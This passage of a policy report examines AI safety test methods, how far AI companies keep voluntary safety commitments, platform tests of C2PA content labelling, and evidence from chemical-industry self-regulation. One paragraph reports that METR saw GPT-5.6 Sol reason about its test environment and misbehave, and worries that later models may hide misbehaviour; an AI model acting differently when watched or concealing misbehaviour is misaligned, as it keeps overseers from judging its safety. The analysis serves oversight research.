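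The International Network's guidance draws more on public bodies. Its advice on elicitation repeatedly cites NIST's draft and work by the UK's AI Security Institute, and it refers readers to METR, among others, for agent tests. Methods from outside the companies also reach them through METR's framework template (2025), which includes the code's rules on trigger points, elicitation and safety margins.

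A developer may also have helped to change how outsiders run a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticised the benchmark's official harness for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves once the record grew too long. With its own settings, OpenAI raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize had used a simple harness to make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. By September it had decided to report results from both a simple harness and a second one that uses the features OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize does not say that OpenAI's criticism was the reason.

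OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its technical point was good, because a test that removes a model's memory is a poor guide to products that keep it. ARC Prize added the new result and kept the old one, so readers can see how much the change matters. A standards body that faces a similar complaint about a safety test could do the same. However, developers usually benefit from lower scores on safety tests, so they have little reason to complain that the harness lowers their models' scores.

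Outside events have also changed what developers test. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led OpenAI to change what it tests. It is harder to tell how often an outside test changes a release. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI no clear reason to hold the model back. The code requires a company to tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision, so the regulator may learn of cases the public does not.

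### Whether to fix the methods now

The case for standardizing test methods now is that developers can otherwise choose the most convenient result. A company that sees its results before choosing a scoring rule can pick one that keeps its model below the threshold, and may sincerely believe it chose the rule on its merits. Common methods would also let outsiders compare companies. Without them, two developers may both report "no successes" when one ran 50 trials in a weak harness and the other ran 300 in a strong one.

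Fixed tasks go out of date quickly. In the Standard harness, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra in one generation of models. A time horizon of over 270 hours is far beyond what METR considers its tasks able to measure. ISO works so slowly that the tasks in a standard could become too easy before the committee finished writing it.

Training to the test is another danger. A model that saw the tasks during training may score well from memory, and a developer could train a model to behave well in one known test without making it safer elsewhere. The International Network therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that handle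 both images and text.

Even when test questions are secret, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment. METR considers the model's fairly open misbehaviour a good sign in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A better score on a fixed test could then indicate greater danger.

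Cost is another objection to a fixed minimum number of trials. One run of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness at Astra's highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000, so ten runs would cost about $260,000. Small developers and non-profit evaluators may not be able to afford many runs. A fixed minimum can also become the usual practice, since a rule requiring 50 trials would give companies a reason to stop at 50.

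These objections apply mainly to standards that specify the tasks, and are much weaker against rules on what a developer must decide in advance and report afterwards. Before testing the model, a developer could write down its harness, the number of trials and how it will treat cheating. Researchers call this preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice. The developer could also report the highest success rate that its results do not rule out. For Brindle, this would mean publishing "up to 5.8 per cent" instead of "no successes". This calculation remains usable when new models appear and when the tasks are secret.

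A developer could still choose unsuitable tasks, and a precise bound on them might give false confidence. But outsiders would know how strong the evidence was for the tasks it chose. The EU could ask for this without reopening the code. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting called on the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply as AI develops.

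## Whether firms in standards groups keep their safety commitments

Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

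Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on how far they had kept these commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. This gap is some evidence that companies which help write industry guidance also keep their word, but the scores reflect only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and the Forum's members differ from the other companies in other ways.

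### How the study scored 16 companies

The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each of which quotes the commitments. A company got a mark if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers read model reports, policies and blog posts, used an AI search tool to find more, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 decisions.

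The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of these, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random at the study's overall rate would have agreed about half the time, so the criteria helped but left much room for judgement. The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, which together are worth 24 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two firms therefore means little, but scoring disputes alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 34 points between two groups.

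OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). IBM had the next highest score, at 53.3 per cent, and Apple had the lowest, at 13.3. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The scores listed in the text for the ten non-members average 39.3 per cent, not 40.7. The grid of individual marks explains the difference. Palantir has 14 marks in the grid, but its score in the text is equal to 11. The researchers awarded the extra three marks, for protecting model weights, by default because they did not consider Palantir a frontier developer. The study's introduction still counts Palantir among the firms that scored zero on this commitment. In the grid, Scale AI also has a mark for sharing information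 with other companies, but it does not have this mark in its detailed table. The gap between members and non-members is 34 or 35 points, depending on which versions are right.

### What the gap is made of

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum got some of their marks for belonging to it. All six got the mark for membership in a forum that shares sensitive information on risks. Stability AI was the only other company to get it, for its commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material. Forum membership also earned all six the mark for sharing non-public safety information with other companies. Meta had claimed to meet this promise by publishing information about its models. The researchers rejected that claim because they counted only sharing that goes beyond public disclosure, but they gave Meta the mark as a Forum member.

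These marks are a fair record of promises kept, since the companies had promised to join such a forum. But they aren't evidence that members behave better, because every member gets them automatically. Removing the first indicator narrows the gap from 33.8 to 31.8 points, and removing both narrows it to 30.5.

Other marks favoured non-members. Eight companies whose main models produce no sound or images automatically got all four marks for labelling such content, and seven of them were outside the Forum. Leaving out these four indicators widens the gap between members and non-members to 37.1 points. With both corrections, the gap is 33.5 points, almost exactly the published figure.

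| Indicators counted | Forum members | Other companies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74.4% | 40.7% | 33.8 |
| Without the two that rest on Forum membership | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30.5 |
| Without the four on labelling content | 70.5% | 33.5% | 37.1 |
| Without all six | 68.1% | 34.6% | 33.5 |
| Only the seven on public reporting | 81.0% | 54.3% | 26.7 |

A company may also miss a mark only because it did not disclose what it did. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of their actions. A firm could protect its model weights well, say nothing about it for sound security reasons, and score zero.

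The gap between Forum members and non-members was 26.7 points on public reporting, where a company that publishes nothing breaks its commitment. It was about 36 points on the other seven commitments together. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from non-members that did things they had never promised to publicise. But the reporting gap may also be smaller because some reporting marks were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. IBM and Nvidia, both outside the Forum, each earned six of the seven reporting marks, more than Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI.

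The indicators also suit companies that build the most capable models. To get the mark for reporting safety evaluations, a company had to publish tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft published safety tests that did not cover such weapons and got no mark. Tests for severe dangers may matter less for a less capable model. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Microsoft's score is based on Phi-4, a small model that the commitments may never have covered.

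### Why the gap cannot show what membership did

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. All the July signatories except Inflection, a chatbot developer, are Forum members, so the data can hardly separate early signing from membership. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, which fits the idea that membership matters more than early signing, but one small company could score low for many reasons.

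Early signing and membership may both result from building the most capable models. The companies that built them were the obvious ones for a government to approach first, and they had the most reason to found a group on the safety of such models. Four of them founded the Forum in the same month they signed the commitments. The four may already have had larger safety teams and published more about their work.

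The gap is more closely linked to whether a company builds frontier models than to its size. Apple and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world, and they scored 13.3 and 50.0 per cent. Researchers usually account for such a difference by comparing members with similar non-members, but here there are almost none. Among the signatories outside the Forum, Cohere and Inflection were perhaps the most similar to its members, and both were far smaller.

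Membership could still have helped. The Forum publishes guidance partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments, and staff who meet regularly may copy each other's good practice. But its brief on the contents of a safety framework came out in November 2024, less than two months before the study's cut-off, so it can't explain much of the gap. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and scored lower than the four founders, either because longer membership helps or because the keenest companies joined first. The study scored each company only once, so it can't show whether Amazon or Meta improved after joining.

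Companies with employees on a formal standards body, however, did not score higher on average in the White House study. Corporate Europe Observatory found in late 2024 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had employees on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. These three Forum members averaged 72.2 per cent in the study. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, from which Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody on the committee, averaged 76.7 per cent. Groups of three are too small to show whether committee work raises or lowers scores, but the result is consistent with scores depending more on the kind of model a company builds than on whether it helps write standards.

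All 16 companies, including Apple, belonged to a standards consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and each received a mark for joining it. The comparison is therefore between companies in one particular standards group and companies in others.

### What later scores add

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators and gave them letter grades in six areas. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. The four companies that had belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024 scored highest: Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). They averaged 2.07, about a C. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.64, about a D−.

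The members' lead varied with the area the experts were grading. It was 1.9 grade points in risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models and let outsiders test them. It was 1.0 in current harms, which draws on safety benchmarks run by outsiders, incidents and military work, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta in that area. The lead was slightly smaller still in existential safety, but only because no company got more than a D+.

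Some of the lead may come from co-operation with the institute. All four members answered its survey, but only one of the other five companies did. A completed survey gives the experts more evidence and is itself an indicator. The two groups also differ by home country, as four of the five non-members are Chinese or French. The fifth, xAI, fell from fourth place to seventh between the previous edition and this one, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta had joined the Forum before both editions, so joining can't explain its rise.

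The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. The companies that retreated include those with the best grades for safety practice. A ranking of safety practice is a poor guide to which companies keep their word, because a company that promises a lot and then retreats may still do more than one that promised little.

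The Seoul commitments of 2024 are simpler to check, because every signatory promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit, and 12 companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a published framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

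All six Forum members had published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. If publishing were unrelated to membership, the chance that all six members would be among the 12 publishers would be about 2.4 per cent, so coincidence is unlikely. The difference may again lie in the kind of company that joins. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks before they promised to at Seoul. Location may also matter. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

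In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see, but that would not fulfil the promise it made at Seoul. Publishing a framework is also a minimal step, because Stelling and colleagues found many commitments in the 12 published frameworks too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

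Forum members do not lead on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from the training data to the effects on society. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses. The five Forum members in the index, which did not cover Microsoft, came in the middle. The group averages imply that these five scored about 38 on average and the other eight about 42.

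The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. Companies that made the effort to prepare their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies.

| Comparison | Date of evidence | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | December 2024 | 74.4% (6 firms) | 40.7% (10 firms) |
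| Seoul signatories with a published framework (METR) | Late 2025 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Transparency, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | 2025 | About 38 (5 firms) | About 42 (8 firms) |
| Safety grade, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | June 2026 | 2.07 (4 firms) | 0.64 (5 firms) |

The transparency index also allows a rough comparison of companies before and after they joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month the previous edition appeared. By the 2025 edition, Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points and Meta's by 29. Scores also fell for Anthropic (by 5), Google (by 6), OpenAI (by 14) and Mistral (by 37), which is outside the Forum. There is no sign in these figures that joining made Amazon or Meta more open, but we can't conclude that it made them less open, because other companies' scores fell too and the researchers had changed many of the indicators.

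### What standards do to investment

In *Crafting an AI Compass*, Canayaz and Wang (2024) tried to isolate the effect of new AI standards on how much companies invest, though they did not measure safety. Comparing countries directly would be misleading, because a country with a thriving AI industry may both invest more and write more standards. Canayaz and Wang therefore looked for an outside event that changes the number of standards without affecting companies in any other way.

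To estimate how AI standards affect companies, the researchers used only the changes in the number of standards that occur when temporary seats on the UN Security Council rotate. When these seats change hands, the number of AI standards from committees run by permanent members, such as the United States, also changes. The researchers attribute this to a change in how many countries on those committees are sympathetic to the permanent members.

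Changes were measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely figures usually vary. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI standards from US-run committees raised research and development spending at the average US company by 0.24 standard deviations, relative to companies in other countries that run committees. The same increase in privacy standards lowered this spending by 0.61 standard deviations.

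The study can't show whether a company that helps to write a standard follows it. It records which countries run the committees, not which companies take part, and its outcomes are spending, patents and company value. Spending might have fallen after privacy standards because companies obeyed a costly rule or because they gave up some projects, and neither would prove that personal data became safer. The method also fails if Security Council seats affect companies in other ways, such as through aid or trade deals. But a study of standards groups would need a similar method, based on a reason for joining that is unrelated to how careful the company already was.

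### A study that could answer the question

To find out whether helping to write a standard improves a company's practice, researchers would need drafting records that show whose staff proposed each clause, who opposed it and how the wording changed. They would also need the date each company adopted the standard, and its internal records from before and after, such as release dates, dated risk reviews and test results. The internal records have to start before drafting begins, because committee members see the text long before publication and may change their practice early. For EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, that would mean records from before the Commission's request of May 2023.

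Finally, the study would need comparison companies. Suppose Brindle, the hypothetical developer with two engineers on a standards committee, reviewed 60 per cent of its releases on time before drafting began and 80 per cent after it adopted the standard. Calder, a similar company that adopted the standard without helping to write it, rose from 40 to 55 per cent. Dunmore, which did neither, rose from 40 to 50 per cent.

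Brindle started 20 points ahead of Calder and finished 25 points ahead. It improved by 20 points and Calder by 15, so the estimated effect of helping to write the standard is 5 points. Comparing only the final figures, as in the White House study, would show just the 25-point gap. Calder improved by 5 points more than Dunmore, so the estimated effect of adopting the standard is also 5 points. Both estimates assume that the three companies would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which several years of earlier records would help to test.

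There are too few frontier developers for their differences to average out. Individual clauses provide more data. Researchers could compare how well Brindle follows the clauses its engineers proposed with how well it follows those they opposed, which would hold everything else about the company constant. They would have to exclude clauses that Brindle met before drafting began.

The evidence would be stronger still if committees chose members at random. A committee with more applicants than places could draw lots, and researchers could then follow the companies that won a place and those that didn't. Failing that, they could study companies that left a committee for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the closure of a local office.

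Outsiders cannot see the drafting records or the companies' internal records, but a regulator could collect both in confidence and publish only the totals. The regulator should also count the faults that reach users.

Researchers could start some of this work with public documents. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of developers' safety frameworks and checks whether the companies announced the changes. In one case, Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights from its policy, but its announcement mentioned only the removal of firm unilateral commitments in general. This method identifies changes in what companies promise, which researchers would then have to compare with what the companies do.

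Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment. The report would list what the company had done to keep the commitment and help readers see whether making it had changed anything. Researchers could also score the companies again on the same 30 indicators, using documents from 2026, and compare each company's new score with its 2024 score. This would still measure disclosure, but it would account for the companies' different starting points. Companies that have joined the Forum since 2024 would be especially worth following.

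## Content provenance as a standard outsiders can test

Outsiders can test whether companies apply C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of images, video and sound. Anyone can make a picture with a company's AI tool, check the file for a signed record, post it on a social network and see whether a label appears. Several large AI developers and platforms sit on the standard's steering committee, so these tests also show whether companies apply a standard they help shape.

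### How a file carries its history

C2PA calls its records Content Credentials. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the questions these records should help people answer about a file, such as who created it, whether AI was used and whether anyone edited it later.

Suppose Brindle, the hypothetical developer, adds an image generator to its assistant, and a user asks for a picture of a flooded street. Brindle's software creates the record in four steps:

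1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, for example that an AI system generated it.
2. It calculates a hash of each assertion and of the image data. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the input changes.
3. It puts the hashes in a list, called a claim, and signs the claim with Brindle's private digital key.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file as a package called a manifest.

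Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the company whose software or hardware made the record. The signature therefore identifies Brindle, not the user.

A program that reads the file recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. If someone has changed "generated by AI" to "taken with a camera", the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger changes the claim as well, the signature check fails. The program also has to check whether the signer is trusted. According to imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard, the specification leaves this to a separate list of trusted signers.

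These checks reveal changes to a record but don't stop anyone from deleting it. Digitpatrox quotes OpenAI's warning that such data can "easily be removed either accidentally or intentionally". A file without a record may be a real photograph or an AI image whose record was removed.

Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest for each round of changes, so the file keeps its history. The history is harder to keep when the file is uploaded, because platforms usually compress images and videos, which changes the data so that it no longer matches the original hash. To keep the history intact, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for the compressed copy. The standard also allows a looser link, such as an invisible watermark, which imgkey says survives moderate changes. Software can use the watermark to find a copy of the record, if someone has stored one and the platform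 looks for it.

C2PA's guidance describes four levels of display. The first is an icon or short text showing that a provenance record exists and whether it is valid. The second summarizes how the file reached its current state, the third gives all the relevant details, and the fourth is a separate tool for forensic investigators. The guidance is advisory, and C2PA does not penalize platforms that ignore it.

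### Who steers the standard

The table lists the AI developers and platforms that founded C2PA or have since joined its steering committee, according to the coalition's news page. The companies' plans and claims come from Wang and colleagues, the journalist Pennington (2025), and company statements quoted by the publication Indicator and in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

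| Company | Joined the committee | What it has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Founder, 2021 | Records on images from its Firefly generator; a web app for adding them to other work |
| Microsoft | Founder, 2021 | Records on output from its AI services; its network LinkedIn will use them to label AI video |
| Google | February 2024 | Better information for users on how content was created and changed |
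| OpenAI | May 2024 | Records on all videos from its generator, Sora |
| Meta | September 2024 | Use of the standard to label AI images on its platforms |
| Amazon | September 2024 | Support for the records in a cloud service that processes video |
| TikTok | July 2026 | Use of the records to label AI video, announced in 2024 |

Twitter also joined in 2021, but is no longer a member since Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

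### What happened to uploaded files

In October 2025, reporters at The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that the file contained a record naming OpenAI and stating that AI had created the video. They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see, which called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. Because the reporters tested only one video, their results don't show how often each platform fails.

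Indicator, which investigates digital deception, released a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool and no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

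Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Link to C2PA in March 2026 | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft, its owner, was on the committee | 67% |
| Pinterest | No committee seat announced | 67% |
| YouTube | Google, its owner, was on the committee | About 50% |
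| TikTok | Ordinary member | About a third |
| Instagram | Meta, its owner, was on the committee | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The three platforms whose owners sat on the committee averaged 44 per cent, and the other two averaged 50. Five platforms are too few to show that a seat makes no difference, but these results don't suggest that it helps. TikTok got its seat four months after labelling about a third of the test files.

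The percentages also depend on which files the tester chose. IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which writes technical standards for news media, reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. If a test uses equal numbers of files from the three companies, LinkedIn scores 67 per cent. It would score 100 per cent without Meta's files and zero with only Meta's files. The figures therefore don't measure what share of the AI content in people's feeds has a label. They are better evidence of which combinations of tool and platform fail.

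### Attaching a record and showing it

A company can attach a provenance record when its AI tool makes a file but fail to show one when users post files on its platform. Google attaches these records more consistently than it did in October 2025, according to Indicator. But Google's YouTube still labelled only about half of the March files.

Meta fell short at both stages. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. Meta instead marks its AI images with a simpler tag designed by IPTC, and Instagram checks for that tag but not for C2PA's records. Meta therefore discloses that its images are AI-made, but not with the standard it helps to steer. In the test, Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

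OpenAI did better. BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI joins C2PA steering committee to combat misinformation and improve transparency* reported that OpenAI, when it joined the committee, planned to attach provenance records to Sora's videos, and The Washington Post found one in its test video. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file. But in October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a record nor a visible watermark, so videos from another company's app built on Sora could lack a record from the start.

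Even when the record reaches the platform, users may not see it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also read the record, label the video as AI-made and then delete the record, so users couldn't find out which company's tool made the video.

Some failures happened because companies applied the standard differently. Google and OpenAI used different versions of it, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler records. IPTC recommends that AI companies attach both C2PA's record and IPTC's tag, so platforms are more likely to find at least one. Committee members could reduce these failures by agreeing on which version to use.

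### Why the White House scores were so high

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored eight developers of audio or visual models on provenance. The eight averaged 83.9 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them were on C2PA's steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six scored 100 per cent. Stability AI scored 75 and Apple scored zero. (The eight individual scores average 84.4, slightly more than the published figure.)

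Meta had a perfect score on its public documents up to the end of 2024, while Instagram labelled 14 per cent of the test images in March 2026. Both results can be right because they measure different things. The study gave one mark each for marking audio, marking images, developing a tool to recognise the company's own content, and working with others on a technical framework. None of these marks depended on whether a social network showed a label. The White House commitment covered content from a company's own AI systems, and Meta and the other platforms had separately promised to label what users post.

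Some marks were also easy to get. Amazon earned the fourth mark just by sitting on C2PA's steering committee, while Microsoft and OpenAI earned it for joining C2PA and working on the standard. Amazon got the mark for audio because its main model produced no audio. Meta's mark for a recognition tool was based on a statement that it was building tools to identify markers at scale.

A company could get that third mark for a tool that the public couldn't use. In October 2025, OpenAI used its detector for Sora's invisible markers only internally, and Google's similar tool, SynthID, was not open to the public either. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

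Company figures can also be hard to interpret when the total is missing. When TikTok joined the committee, C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labelled over 3 billion pieces of AI content, using Content Credentials, watermarks and labels that users add themselves. The announcement includes no estimate of how much AI content is on TikTok, so readers can't tell what share was labelled. If it was 90 per cent, the platform missed about 330 million pieces, but if it was a third, the platform missed about 6 billion.

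### The companies' explanations

Google told The Washington Post that Content Credentials are one part of its strategy and that adoption "will take time". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first findings and described labelling as a work in progress. The improvement by March supports that description for Pinterest and TikTok, but not for Instagram.

Platforms face technical difficulties, including compression, competing versions of the standard and deciding what counts as AI content. Meta once put "Made by AI" labels on real photographs, which angered photographers. It later changed the wording to "AI info" and, according to Digitpatrox, made the labels much harder to spot. Platforms have reason to be cautious, since labeling too readily can mislead people about real pictures.

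LinkedIn recognised both Google's and OpenAI's records in March, so platforms can overcome the difference between versions. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA's standard immediately and lack only the will. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked media, said AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Both are outside the companies and can't see how many engineers work on the problem. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, asked companies to name the specific technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

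In 2024 Meta said it would label AI images, and Pinterest said the same in April 2025, but neither promised to mark video. The Washington Post's test used a video, so it doesn't show that either company broke its promise. The March result for Instagram is harder for Meta to explain, because all 105 files were images.

These tests can't measure how well labels protect people from deliberate deception. Indicator used tools from three large companies that say they mark their output, but a careful forger would use a tool that doesn't, or delete the record before posting. A picture with a valid record can also mislead, as when a real photograph of a flood appears with the wrong date and place.

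The results are also weak evidence about the rest of a company's safety work. Attaching records to Sora's videos doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models well for help with cyberattacks, and Instagram's poor labelling doesn't show that Meta tests badly. Different teams may do the two jobs, and a company may care more about one than the other. Finding a missing label takes a few minutes, but looking for a dangerous capability can take weeks and require privileged access to the model.

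But upload tests can help show whether a law changes what companies do. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available". Researchers could post the same files before and after the requirement takes effect, in California and in places without such a law, and compare how the labelling rates change.

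## What chemical plants, factories and workplaces show about standards and safety

AI developers publish too little about their internal practice for researchers to tell whether standards improve it. The chemical industry is easier to study because the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports from factories since 1987 on their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals. Researchers can use these reports to compare how releases change at firms that follow a voluntary standard and at firms that don't.

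### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage them all.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, transport and other matters, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify an amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove,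 but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

Members also had to make their environmental and safety policies public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

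King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and type. Members polluted more than comparable firms in 1990 and improved more slowly afterwards.

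Members may have differed from other firms in some lasting way that the data didn't record. To allow for this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this second test relies entirely on firms that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, but weaker reason to think it slowed improvement.

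The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that hadn't joined. Someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the programme with reductions that would have happened anyway.

The programme seems to have been better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. An industry can reduce this harm by becoming safer or by persuading outsiders that it has.

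### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Companies choose whether to join, and researchers have to account for this when they measure the effect of membership. Heavy polluters may join because they need the good publicity, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Firms that already have to cut pollution may join because membership costs them little extra, which would make the programme look better than it is.

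Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons a company might join the programme that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if officials in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, membership then costs Dow less. Dow is therefore more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant too. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so if membership that results from this pressure is associated with higher or lower emissions in Louisiana, the programme is a likely cause.

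They applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Emissions across all the plants fell by 4 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back by more than three and a half years of average progress.

The method fails if a company's plants share technology, because what Dow learned in New Jersey could then reduce emissions in Louisiana directly. The result also depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year, while other firms' fell by only 2.6 per cent. After adjustment, the paper found no reduction from membership and, in several tests, an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. The evidence that membership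 failed to cut pollution is fairly strong, but the size of any increase is uncertain.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a more favourable result for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. By their main estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A simpler method, which compares members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

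In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had more accidents than others before any adjustment, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. That may be because members ran more dangerous plants. But the main estimate implies that they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other firms.

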